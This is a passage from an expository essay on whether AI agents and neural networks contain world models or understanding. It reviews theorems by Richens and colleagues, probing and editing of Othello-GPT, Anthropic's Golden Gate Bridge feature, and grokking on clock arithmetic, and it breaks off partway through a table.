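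Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version of the theorem for every regulator that can keep a situation within acceptable limits, but they had to change what having a model means. Under their definition, an outside observer interprets each internal state of the regulator as a belief about which states the environment might be in, and these beliefs must update consistently as the regulator acts and senses. Such an interpretation always exists, even for a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, which the observer can interpret as a permanent belief that the door is somewhere acceptable. Virgo and colleagues accept that some of these models are trivial. A more informative theorem has to require more of the agent than keeping a situation within acceptable limits.

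### Adapting when causes change

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) require an agent to make good decisions after someone changes how its environment works, with no chance to practise first.

A ship's captain can illustrate the method. Suppose a trip in calm weather earns 1, a trip in a storm loses 4, and staying in port earns nothing. Sailing is then worthwhile only if the chance of a storm is below 20%. As in the earlier weather example, storms follow low pressure 80% of the time. The captain has no barometer, but learns that someone will force the pressure low with probability q and will otherwise prevent any storm. The chance of a storm is therefore 0.8q, so a captain who decides perfectly will sail if q is below 0.25 and stay in port if it is above. An observer who knows the payoffs and sees the decision switch at 0.25 can divide 0.2 by 0.25 to get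 0.8. This is a causal fact about the weather, the probability that a storm would follow if someone lowered the pressure.

Richens and Everitt prove that an observer who knows the agent's optimal decision under every such change can reconstruct all the causal structure upstream of the agent's payoff. This structure includes which variables influence which, and how strongly, even for variables the agent never sees. The barometer's needle is not upstream of storms, so the theorem does not guarantee that the observer could recover how the needle works.

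If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the observer can recover an approximate model. Richens and Everitt measure the shortfall as regret, the gap between the agent's average payoff and the best possible one. When regret is small, the errors in the model grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may go undetected. They also prove the converse, that a good enough causal model is sufficient for low regret after such changes.

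The proof makes several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the environment. This fits forecasting, diagnosis and the captain, but not a robot that moves things around. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases.
- The agent knows what has changed. This makes its task easier, so an agent that copes with unannounced changes must know at least as much.
- The agent copes with changes to every relevant variable, and with random mixtures of those changes.
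- The environment is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions, such as one where a variable affects how much the payoff fluctuates but not its average.

The most demanding assumption is the range of changes the agent must handle. Richens and Everitt describe a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. To judge the patients' risks without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. But no doctor can cope with every possible change to a patient's body. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that handles fewer changes to have a less complete causal model, but their theorem does not establish how much such an agent must know.

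The theorem also does not imply that training can produce such an agent. If the data do not show whether pressure moves the needle or the needle changes the pressure, a learner needs another assumption before it can adapt reliably to changes in either.

### Pursuing many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goals instead. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and this dependence stays the same over time. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation of these transition probabilities, written P_ss′(a), which is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.

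The simplest goals are to reach a given state or take a given action, either now, at the next step, or eventually. Richens and colleagues combine these into sequences and let the agent choose between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to carry out all the steps of a repair or to find an engineer. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

They do not require perfection. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this agent must succeed at least 45% of the time. They also assume that the agent never chooses at random. They then prove that its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

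|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a transition with a probability of 0.3, the error is at most 0.068 for an agent with δ = 0.1 at depth 101. The bound is about the same for an agent with δ = 0.9, which may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, if it maintains that rate up to depth 1,001. An agent that is competent over the long term therefore needs accurate information even if it usually fails. Rare events are an exception, because if the true probability is 0.001, the first agent's bound is about 0.005, so the agent might treat the event as impossible.

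### How choices reveal a probability

Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes and then swings shut. An observer who does not know this figure asks the robot to push the door ten times and achieve one of two outcomes, either at most k openings or more than k. The goal requires a different first action for each outcome, so the robot's first action shows which one it has chosen. The observer repeats this with different values of k.

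| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | More than k |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | More than k |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | More than k |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | At most k |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | At most k |

An optimal robot switches at k = 3, so the observer estimates the probability as 3/10. This matches the true probability exactly only by luck, because a door that opened on 27% or 33% of pushes would produce the same switch. More pushes give a finer estimate but require a deeper goal, and ten pushes already need a depth of 21. Richens and colleagues' published algorithm subtracts 0.5 from the switching point, which would give an estimate of 0.25 here.

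A less competent robot could switch at a wider range of values of k. If δ is 0.5, the robot may choose the worse alternative whenever it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. That allows either choice at k = 2 and k = 3, so the switch could come at 2, 3 or 4. The observer only has to know which action the robot would take first, so the robot doesn't need to push the door ten times. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model.

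The method fails for agents that pursue only immediate goals. If a robot wants the door open at the next step, it needs to know which action is most likely to open it, but not how likely. Pushing is the best choice whether it works 1% or 99% of the time, provided nothing else works better. Richens and colleagues prove that, for such goals, even perfect choices can't be used to infer any limits on the transition probabilities. This does not show that next-word predictors lack world models, because a language model outputs probabilities for many words, which can carry more information than a single best action.

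Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. Still, with goals of depth 50, the procedure's average error fell from about 0.16 to 0.03 as the agents' training increased from 500 steps to 10,000. But the agents were designed to estimate transition probabilities and plan with them, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a built-in model, not that agents without one would develop it.

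The agents in the two theorems also need different knowledge. A table of transition probabilities can show that air pressure and a barometer's needle will fall together tomorrow without showing which causes the other to fall. An agent can pursue every goal in that environment without knowing the direction of cause. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one.

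### Chance, hidden states and uneven competence

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random. The observer now looks for the point where the robot's more frequent choice changes. This works only if δ is below one half, because a robot that tossed a fair coin between the two alternatives would always achieve at least half the best success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing. In the paper's example, with a true probability of 0.35, 20 attempts and δ = 0.2, the estimate could be 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35.

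Cifuentes also shows that much simpler questions are enough for agents that do not randomise. The observer could ask the robot to choose between the door opening on one push and staying shut for several pushes in a row. If the door opens on 30% of pushes, an optimal robot prefers three straight failures (34%) to one opening, but prefers one opening to four straight failures (24%). From those two choices, the observer can infer that the probability of the door opening is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

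The extension to partly hidden environments is more surprising, since it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that an agent can achieve the goals in the proof by moving at random, because it will eventually return to the door and push it. Only the first choice, between the two alternatives, requires knowledge. The goals concern the true state of the environment, so the agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. The result would not hold if the goals concerned only what the agent observes, because when every state looks the same, an agent can achieve such goals as well as possible without knowing any transition probabilities.

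Real agents are also better at some things than others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if an agent is not optimal and considers only its current state and goal, no value of δ below 1 holds at every depth. They therefore examine one transition at a time. If the agent does well on goals that isolate a transition, its choices closely determine that transition's probability. If it does badly, they can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. Their method needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to check which transitions the agent handles well enough.

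In a maze with 625 states, the agent reliably fetched a key and unlocked a door when these were at transitions that had passed, but it often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were at transitions that had failed. Success at one task is therefore poor evidence about an agent's model of the rest of its environment. This matters for systems such as coding agents, which work in settings that are far larger and harder to observe than these mazes, and whose competence nobody has measured across every goal.

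### From recoverable information to understanding

These theorems show that an observer can recover information about the environment from an agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses this information to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what it knows. For example, a version of Block's lookup machine would store the best action for every goal and every history of events. An observer could extract the door's 30% from its choices, although nothing in the machine calculates with that number. Like Block's, this table would be too large to build, because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, as Cifuentes notes. But the theorems do not establish that real agents plan with a model rather than a table.

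The agent may also be able to use the information only for choosing actions. The observer calculates a probability from the robot's choices, but the robot might be unable to report that probability or apply it to another problem. In principle, a physicist could work out a lot about balance from how a cyclist steers, but few people would conclude that the cyclist understands mechanics.

Explanation requires more than the model in the 2025 theorem. Suppose the door sticks because damp has swollen the wood. The model includes the chance that a push will open the door, but it need not include the reason the door sticks. If the robot has no way to dry the wood, the model might not show whether drying it would help. Richens and Everitt's agent must choose well after someone changes the dampness, so we can infer from its decisions how the door depends on dampness. That is much closer to the what-if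 knowledge that Woodward uses to measure understanding.

A defender of machine understanding can reply that understanding requires nothing more. On ability accounts, understanding why the door sticks is the ability to do the right things with the explanation. An agent that chose well after any change to the wood, the hinges or the weather would be using the causal facts the way someone who understood them does. Any further "grasp" would make no difference to its decisions. Richens and Everitt take a similar view, writing that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", where "understanding" means having learned a causal model.

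This is a strong reply for an agent that meets the theorem's conditions, at least on accounts that do not also require it to put explanations into words. But most of the reply's strength comes from those conditions, because choosing well under every possible change is already most of the ability these accounts require. A defender could therefore credit the agent with understanding without the theorem. The theorem also shows that no set of shortcuts could produce this ability without containing the causal information. The defender must also accept that a big enough lookup machine would understand the door. Anyone who rejects this has to add a condition about how an agent makes its choices, and a theorem about behaviour alone cannot show that an agent meets that condition.

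## Reading and editing what trained networks represent

Researchers have to look inside a system to find out how it makes its choices. Their main tools are probes, which read information from a network's activations, and activation edits, which test whether the network uses that information.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe turns a list of activations, x, into a score. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, b:

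score = w·x + b

A positive score means yes and a negative score means no. Suppose researchers want to know whether a layer of a weather network, with only three activations, encodes low air pressure. They run the network on many days of data, record the activations and label each day using the true pressure. A program then adjusts w and b to fit the scores to the labels as closely as possible, without changing the network's own weights. The program might find w = (2, −1, 0) and b = −1. A day with activations (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) then scores 1.8 − 0.2 − 1 = 0.6, so the probe classifies the pressure as low. A day with activations (0.3, 0.4, 0.5) scores −0.8, so the probe classifies it as high.

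Geometrically, three activations are the coordinates of a point in space. The probe divides that space with a flat surface, and points on one side count as low pressure. The weights w give the direction perpendicular to the surface, which researchers call the direction for low pressure.

A probe's high accuracy means little without comparisons. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of activations, so a probe trained on few examples can fit any labels, even random ones. Researchers therefore test it on new examples. They also need to compare its accuracy with that of a fixed guess, because if the pressure is high on 70 days in 100, always answering "high" is right 70% of the time. Other useful comparisons are with probes trained on the raw input and on the activations of an untrained network, whose random weights scramble the input but preserve much of its information.

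A probe that passes these tests may still be detecting a related property instead of the intended one. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of a probe for politicians in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). If the texts without politicians also contain no politics and no people, the probe may be detecting politics or people.

### Why an edit is stronger evidence

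A probe can find information that the rest of the network ignores. Researchers test whether the network uses the information by changing the activations. In the weather example, adding 0.4 × w to the second day's activations gives (1.1, 0, 0.5), which scores 1.2. The probe now reads low pressure, although the input still describes a high-pressure day. If the network starts to forecast a storm, its forecast depends on something in the direction of w.

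Edits need comparisons too, since a big enough push in any direction can disrupt a network's output. Researchers can check that a random push of the same size does not have the same effect. The evidence is best when they can predict exactly how the output should change. Board games are useful here because their rules determine which moves each position allows.

### From a list of moves to a board

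*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) reports the Othello experiment that impressed Ng. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

This makes the position hard to read off a list of moves. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Suppose Black plays E3, White plays D3 and Black plays C5. White's move traps the disc on D4 and turns it white, and Black's next move turns it black again. D4 doesn't appear in the list of moves, so finding its colour requires working out what each move did.

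Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games made up of random legal moves. It received only tokens for the squares where players had placed discs, without the rules or a picture of the board, and its training did not reward good play. On new games, the move it rated most probable was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. A second version, trained on a much smaller set of championship games, chose an illegal move about 5% of the time.

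The network might have memorised games, so the researchers trained another one without any game that opens with C5, one of four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of the tree of possible games. When they tested the network on games from the missing quarter, its error rate was 0.02%. A stored list of games could not have produced this result, but heuristics that apply to many games could have. The network may also have seen some of the test positions in training, because different orders of moves can lead to the same position.

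Next, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, not much better than the error of about 27% for an untrained network. Always guessing "empty" would have misclassified 47%. They then tried non-linear probes, which were small neural networks that could respond to combinations of activations. The error fell to 1.7% at the seventh layer, while for the untrained network it stayed at about 26%.

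The researchers then edited the network's representation of the board by adjusting its activations in small steps until the probe's output matched the new board. They had to repeat the edit in several layers, because later layers otherwise drew on information that still reflected the original board. After the three moves above, for example, White can legally play D6, F3 or F5. If the disc on D4 were white, B6, F2, F4 and F6 would also be legal, so changing D4 to white in the activations should make the network favour all seven moves.

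In 1,000 test positions, the researchers compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting the illegal moves it favoured and the legal ones it missed. The unedited network averaged 2.68 errors, and the edited network averaged 0.12. In another 1,000 cases they chose boards that no legal game could produce, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This second result is especially hard to explain as memory of move lists, because none lead to those boards.

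### Doubts about the probes

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell recalls being unimpressed by this evidence. A powerful enough non-linear probe could compute the board by itself, even if the activations contained only a compressed list of moves. The comparison with the untrained network partly answers this objection, since the same kind of probe failed there. But training might have stored the moves in a form that made the board easier to compute. The edits are stronger evidence against the objection because they changed the network's own predictions.

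Beckmann and Queloz discuss a different objection, which a reviewer of their paper suggested. Jet streams are fast, narrow bands of wind high in the atmosphere. A climate model may have no variable for jet streams, but someone who knows what to look for can still find them in its calculations. Few people would say the model understands jet streams. Perhaps the Othello board is in the network's activations only in the way that jet streams are in the climate model's calculations.

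### "Mine" and "yours"

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes had failed because they labelled discs as black or white, while the network encodes them as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player whose turn it is. With these labels, linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for black and white.

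A simple case shows why the labels matter. Suppose one activation, m, is 1 when a disc is "mine" and −1 when it is "yours", and another, t, is 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's.

| Disc | Turn | m | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black's | 1 | 1 |
| Black | White's | −1 | −1 |
| White | Black's | −1 | 1 |
| White | White's | 1 | −1 |

A linear probe for black discs would need a score, w₁m + w₂t + b, that is positive in the top two rows and negative in the bottom two. If we add the scores for the top two rows, the m and t terms cancel and leave 2b, so b must be positive. Adding the scores for the bottom two also leaves 2b, so b must be negative. No linear probe can therefore find the black discs, although m alone separates "mine" from "yours". A non-linear probe can combine m with t, which probably explains why Li and colleagues needed one.

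Nanda and colleagues could then edit the board just by adding one of these directions to the activations at each layer. Adding the direction for "empty" removed a disc. They also found a direction for discs that had changed colour on the latest move, and could use it to reverse the change. The table gives the average number of errors in each experiment.

| Experiment | Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with it |
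|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Change a disc's colour | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues | Change a disc's colour, giving an impossible board | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Reverse the latest change of colour | 1.69 | 0.49 |

Mitchell and collaborators tried to disprove these findings but failed, and Mitchell came to find them impressive. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later trained seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that the models formed very similar representations of the board despite their different designs.

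### Three replies about jet streams

Beckmann and Queloz think these results answer the jet-stream objection. They argue first that the network stores the board in a simple form that a person can recognise. But a jet stream may be just as easy to read from a climate model, because its strength in a region is roughly the average of the model's wind speeds there, and an average is a weighted sum.

Linear probes also work well on networks trained on weather data. *Tracing the Unlabeled Storm* (2026) used linear probes to recover five atmospheric quantities from one such network. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, their scores ranged from 0.67 for east–west wind to 0.85 for geopotential, a quantity closely related to air pressure. Non-linear probes improved these scores by at most 0.02. A network may keep a quantity in an easily readable form simply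 because the quantity was in its input, so a linear probe's success is weak evidence of understanding.

Beckmann and Queloz next argue from the shape of the board. They plotted the directions that Nanda's probes had found for the 64 squares, and neighbouring squares lay close together, forming a recognisable grid. They acknowledge that Li and colleagues saw a weaker, more jumbled grid even for an untrained network. Part of the pattern may therefore come from the method, perhaps because neighbouring squares tend to have similar contents. Beckmann and Queloz also did not test whether the network uses the grid.

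Finally, they point out that the board affects which moves the network predicts. This is their best argument, but it also applies to climate models. If someone changed the winds that make up a model's jet stream, its simulated storms would move.

It seems more sensible to accept that a climate model does model jet streams, in the limited sense that some of its variables track them and influence its forecasts. The Othello network models the board in at least this sense, and it learned to do so without anyone telling it there was a board. The objection still applies to anyone who infers understanding from such a model alone.

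### How the network works out the board

Probes and edits reveal little about how a network arrives at a representation. In 2024, students in a training programme that Nanda had created studied how Othello-GPT computes the board. According to Mitchell, they mainly found a large collection of local rules. A single unit in the network carries out one such rule, which is that if a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 should count as "yours".

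The rule usually works because A4 is at the edge of the board, and a player who moves there has often captured discs along the row. Those discs now belong to the player who has just moved, so they are "yours" to the player who moves next. But the rule is sometimes wrong, because the player may have captured discs on a diagonal instead, and other rules then have to outweigh it. The students conjectured that the network combines many such rules rather than using a single compact procedure to work out captures.

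Other evidence also suggests that shallow calculations are enough to work out much of the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe classified 90.8% of squares correctly at the first of eight layers, and that linear probes worked even on a one-layer version of the network.

Mitchell compares this collection of rules to Ptolemy's epicycles, because it makes good predictions but would be hard to adapt to a 10×10 board. The network's design may partly explain why it uses so many rules. Nanda and colleagues note that a network of this type would need about 60 layers to replay a full game one move at a time, as a person would, and Othello-GPT has eight. It has to work out much of the board at once, and many simultaneous local checks are a natural way to do so. A completely general procedure might also look like a mass of local checks if a network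 carried it out in parallel.

The results of the edits still hold, because the network's predictions depend on the board it computes, regardless of how it computes that board. But the local rules weaken the case that the network has learned the principle behind captures, which someone who understood Othello could apply anywhere on a board of any size.

### Places and dates

Researchers have also used linear probes on networks trained on ordinary text. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark studied Llama-2 language models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. They gave each model the names of places, people and other things, and recorded the activations for the last token of each name. They then trained linear probes on these activations to predict a place's latitude and longitude, or a date.

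These probes output a number instead of a yes or no. A probe for latitude multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, and training chooses weights that bring its predictions close to the true latitudes. Since a layer has thousands of activations, many sets of weights could fit the training places closely and fail on others. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore chose weights that minimised the total squared error plus a penalty,

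‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where A contains the activations, Y the true coordinates and W the weights. The penalty λ discourages large weights. They chose its size by repeatedly leaving out some of the training data and checking how well the probe predicted it.

The probes recovered both places and dates. They worked better in larger models, and their accuracy rose through roughly the first half of each model's layers. A plot of the predicted coordinates looks like a rough map of the world, and people often cite it as evidence that language models build world models.

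A model that had learned only which country each city is in could still produce a rough map, placing most European cities within a few hundred kilometres of their true positions. To see whether the activations contain more detailed geographic information, researchers have to compare errors within countries as well as across the globe. The map could also come from the regularities of word use that Li and colleagues discussed.

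A successful probe does not show that a model uses latitude and longitude. Chen and colleagues' later edits are better evidence of use, because they made models worse at naming a city's country. But the experiment tested only one use of geography. A person who knows where Lisbon and Warsaw are can also work out which is further west, which has the earlier sunrise, and roughly how far apart they are. Each of these uses would need its own experiment.

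### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

To train a probe, researchers must decide in advance what to look for. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic, using a method that finds directions without labels.

Language models seem to represent far more properties than a layer has units. They can do this with directions that overlap slightly, so a single unit helps represent many unrelated properties. A sparse autoencoder is a second network used to separate these properties. It rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, then reconstructs the activations from that list. Training penalises it for using more than a few non-zero numbers at a time. Each number in the list corresponds to a direction, called a feature. Researchers examine the inputs that activate a feature most strongly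 to see what it responds to.

Templeton and colleagues found millions of features, one of which responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish several tests of this feature, including sensitivity, which is whether it responds when the bridge comes up. The feature responded to the bridge's name and to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF". According to Anthropic, it also responded to discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and similar features respond to pictures too.

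A feature for famous landmarks in general would also respond to this bridge, so the researchers tested whether the feature was specific to it. They found that only inputs about the bridge activated the feature very strongly, while weaker activations were less specific. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time when the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge, and warns that naming features after their strongest activations can give false confidence.

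Both findings can be true because very little text is about the bridge. Suppose 10 passages in a million mention it and activate the feature strongly, while one in a thousand of the others activates it faintly. Then about 1,000 of the feature's 1,010 activations would be on passages that don't mention the bridge, even though every strong activation would be correct. The faint activations matter if later layers respond to them, which a list of the strongest examples cannot show.

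Templeton and colleagues also tested whether the feature affects what the model writes. They held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, an activation edit called steering. The model then brought up the bridge in conversations about any topic, and when they asked about its physical form, it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

This shows that the feature influences the output, but the edit pushed the model far outside its normal range. The edit is also less informative than the Othello edits, because the rules of Othello specified exactly which moves should become legal, while the main prediction here was that the model would talk about the bridge more. A stricter experiment could replace the feature with one for Brooklyn Bridge, using activations of normal size, and check whether the model's answers about the bridge's city, colour and opening date all changed correctly.

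Still, recognising the same bridge from a Greek sentence and an English nickname partly meets Strevens's requirement that someone who grasps a thing can recognise it in varied circumstances. Beckmann and Queloz treat such features as the basis of conceptual understanding, the lowest of three levels in their account. They also report a feature, found by Tarng and colleagues in 2025, that responds to the word "eye" in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley face, and to computer code that draws eyes.

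Researchers still dispute how reliable sparse autoencoders are. Beckmann and Queloz cite evidence that these autoencoders can split one property into several features or pick up statistical accidents. A feature found this way is therefore best treated as a hypothesis, which researchers can test by editing the original network.

### How widely a network uses a representation

An editing experiment measures the effect on one kind of output, for the inputs the researchers tried. Even Othello-GPT, which has a single task, may not use its representation of the board the same way throughout a game. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which all 64 squares became readable with the layer at which the legal moves did. If the network worked out its moves entirely from the board, the board should become readable first. From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes became readable first,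 and this happened more often as the game went on.

They suggest that the network uses shortcuts late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. But edits to the network's internal board still worked on late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network seems to use the board and the shortcuts together. Probes and successful edits would not have revealed the shortcuts without this further comparison.

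The problem is much greater for language models, which people use for many different tasks. A model might use its representation of geography to name countries but rely on familiar phrases to answer questions about flight times. Researchers who find that a model uses a representation for one task have little reason to assume that it also explains the model's success at others.

### States and causes

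It is also hard to tell from an edit whether a network represents one thing as causing another. If researchers push a weather network's activations towards a low barometer reading and the network forecasts a storm, they might conclude that it treats the reading as a cause of storms.

But the edit does not specify why the needle is low. If the rest of the network processes the change as an ordinary observation, it should forecast a storm, but if it processes the change as someone moving the needle by hand, the forecast should stay the same. Although the researchers intervened on the network, it may process the result as an observation. To distinguish these cases, they would need to give it reports of people tampering with barometers and check whether its forecasts still followed the needle.

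Othello cannot settle this question, because the legal moves depend only on the current position and whose turn it is. A white disc on D4 allows the same moves whether White placed it there, a capture turned it white, or someone swapped it by hand. A network can therefore pass every test of legal moves by representing the current position, without representing how it arose.

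## Whether networks learn one rule or many shortcuts

Othello-GPT's predictions depend on a model of the board, but the network computes the board's state with many local rules. Whether this counts against understanding depends on how much understanding requires compactness. Friedman and Kitcher think it matters a great deal, because people understand things by deriving many facts from a few principles. On their view, a network that had replaced thousands of separate answers with one rule would be much closer to understanding than a network with thousands of shortcuts.

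Clock arithmetic makes the difference easy to see. Nine hours after five o'clock is two o'clock, so on a 12-hour clock 5 + 9 = 2. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12, and it works the same way with any number of hours. A clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Someone could memorise all of them, or learn to add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more.

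Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, makes this comparison exact by measuring the length of descriptions. A hypothesis H compresses some data D if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

Here L(D) is the length of a plain list of the data, L(H) is the length of the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the length of the extra information needed to recover the data from the hypothesis. The rule for the 113-hour clock takes one line and needs no extra information. A memorised table is as long as the list, so it doesn't compress the data. But a bad shortcut can also compress data. If a network treats rulers as a sign of cancer, that rule gives a short description of its training photographs, so Freeborn also requires the regularity to hold beyond the training sample.

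### From memorising to generalising

Neural networks sometimes switch from recalling memorised answers to applying a general rule. Beckmann and Queloz recount that a researcher discovered this after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. The network had long since memorised its training examples, but with further training it suddenly began to answer new ones correctly. Researchers call this "grokking", after a science-fiction word for deep understanding.

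Neel Nanda, who also worked on Othello-GPT, studied the effect with other collaborators in a small network trained on the 113-hour clock. The network received a token for each number, with no information about what the tokens meant or how to add. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Freeborn found the same pattern when he trained a slightly different network on 60% of the sums (about 7,700) and tested it on the rest. A stored table of the training sums would not have helped with the unseen ones, so both networks must have learned something more general.

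The change inside Nanda's network was gradual, although its accuracy on unseen sums jumped suddenly. At various points in training, his team switched off the components that carried out the general method, to see how well the network did from memory alone. They also switched off everything else, to test the general method by itself. They found that the general method had formed before the jump, which came while training was removing the memorised answers.

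The researchers also used weight decay, which pushed the network to drop those answers. It penalises large weights and so favours simpler solutions. Freeborn reports that without this penalty such networks go on memorising indefinitely. Accuracy on the training sums was already perfect, so it could not have driven the change.

### Adding by turning

Nanda's team examined the network's weights and found that it adds by combining rotations. To take a small example, each hour on a 12-hour clock is a twelfth of a full turn, or 30°, so 5 becomes a turn of 150° and 9 a turn of 270°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, and 60° stands for 2. A full turn leads back to the start, so combining the rotations automatically subtracts 12.

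The network represents each turn by its cosine and sine, the coordinates of a point on a circle. It combines two turns, a and b, using formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

The cosine and sine of 150° are −0.87 and 0.5, and those of 270° are 0 and −1. The first formula gives (−0.87 × 0) − (0.5 × −1) = 0.5, and the second gives (0.5 × 0) + (−0.87 × −1) = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°.

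To choose an answer, the network in effect turns back by each candidate's angle and scores the candidate by the cosine of the remaining angle. Turning back by the angle for 2 leaves 0°, which scores 1, the highest possible. Turning back by the angle for 3 leaves −30°, which scores 0.87. On the 113-hour clock, neighbouring numbers are only about 3° apart, so a neighbour of the right answer would score 0.998.

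The network avoids near-ties by doing the same calculation on five circles at once, with the numbers spaced differently on each. The table shows how three circles would separate some candidate answers to 5 + 9 on the 12-hour clock. An hour is 30° on the first circle, 90° on the second and 120° on the third.

| Candidate | 30° circle | 90° circle | 120° circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
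| 3 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

2 and 6 look the same on the second circle, and 2, 5 and 8 look the same on the third, but only the right answer scores well on all three circles.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that this network has the main features philosophers look for in explanatory understanding. It has replaced separate facts with one true principle that covers all of them, including those absent from its training data. Freeborn agrees that it gets the right answers for the right kind of reason, but sees no sign that it grasps arithmetic more generally. For example, there is no way to ask the network what 5 + 9 would be on a 114-hour clock.

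An ordinary clock also adds by rotation. If someone sets it to five and moves the hour hand forward nine hours, it shows two, but nobody thinks the clock understands addition. Remarkably, the network learned to use rotation from examples, whereas a clockmaker built it into the clock. But anyone who credits the network with understanding purely because of the mechanism it now has would seem to have to credit the clock with some understanding too.

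### How language models add

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied how several language models do arithmetic and called what they found a "bag of heuristics". According to Freeborn, the models combined many partial rules rather than memorising the answers or learning the general rule. Some of these partial rules applied only to numbers in a certain range. One might favour answers in the nineties when one number is in the thirties and the other is just under 60.

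Researchers at Anthropic found a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 when it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum at about 92. Another computed the last digit, 5, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct. This method is reliable as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. An estimate of 89 would have given 85.

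The rule for last digits is exact and works for whole numbers of any size, so at least part of Claude's method isn't shallow. The rule is itself clock arithmetic, on a clock with ten hours. Like Claude, Nanda's network combines several calculations that are inadequate on their own. But each of its circles handles every possible sum in the same way, and together they always single out the right answer, a guarantee that Claude's estimate lacks.

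These findings concern sums that a model answers in one step. Nikankin's team used only numbers short enough for the models to read as single tokens. A model that writes out its working can add long numbers column by column, and then needs its internal shortcuts only for single digits. Freeborn also says that language models fail more often as numbers get larger, but the study he cites is from 2019 and is weak evidence about current systems.

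Later work suggests that models also use shortcuts for tasks other than addition. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) attributes models' comparisons of quantities to heuristics tied to particular numbers and units. Someone who understood measurement would use the same method for any units, converting both quantities to a common unit and comparing them.

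### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to divide understanding into three tiers. They start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how things are connected, and each tier involves a different kind of connection.

| Tier | What the network connects | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
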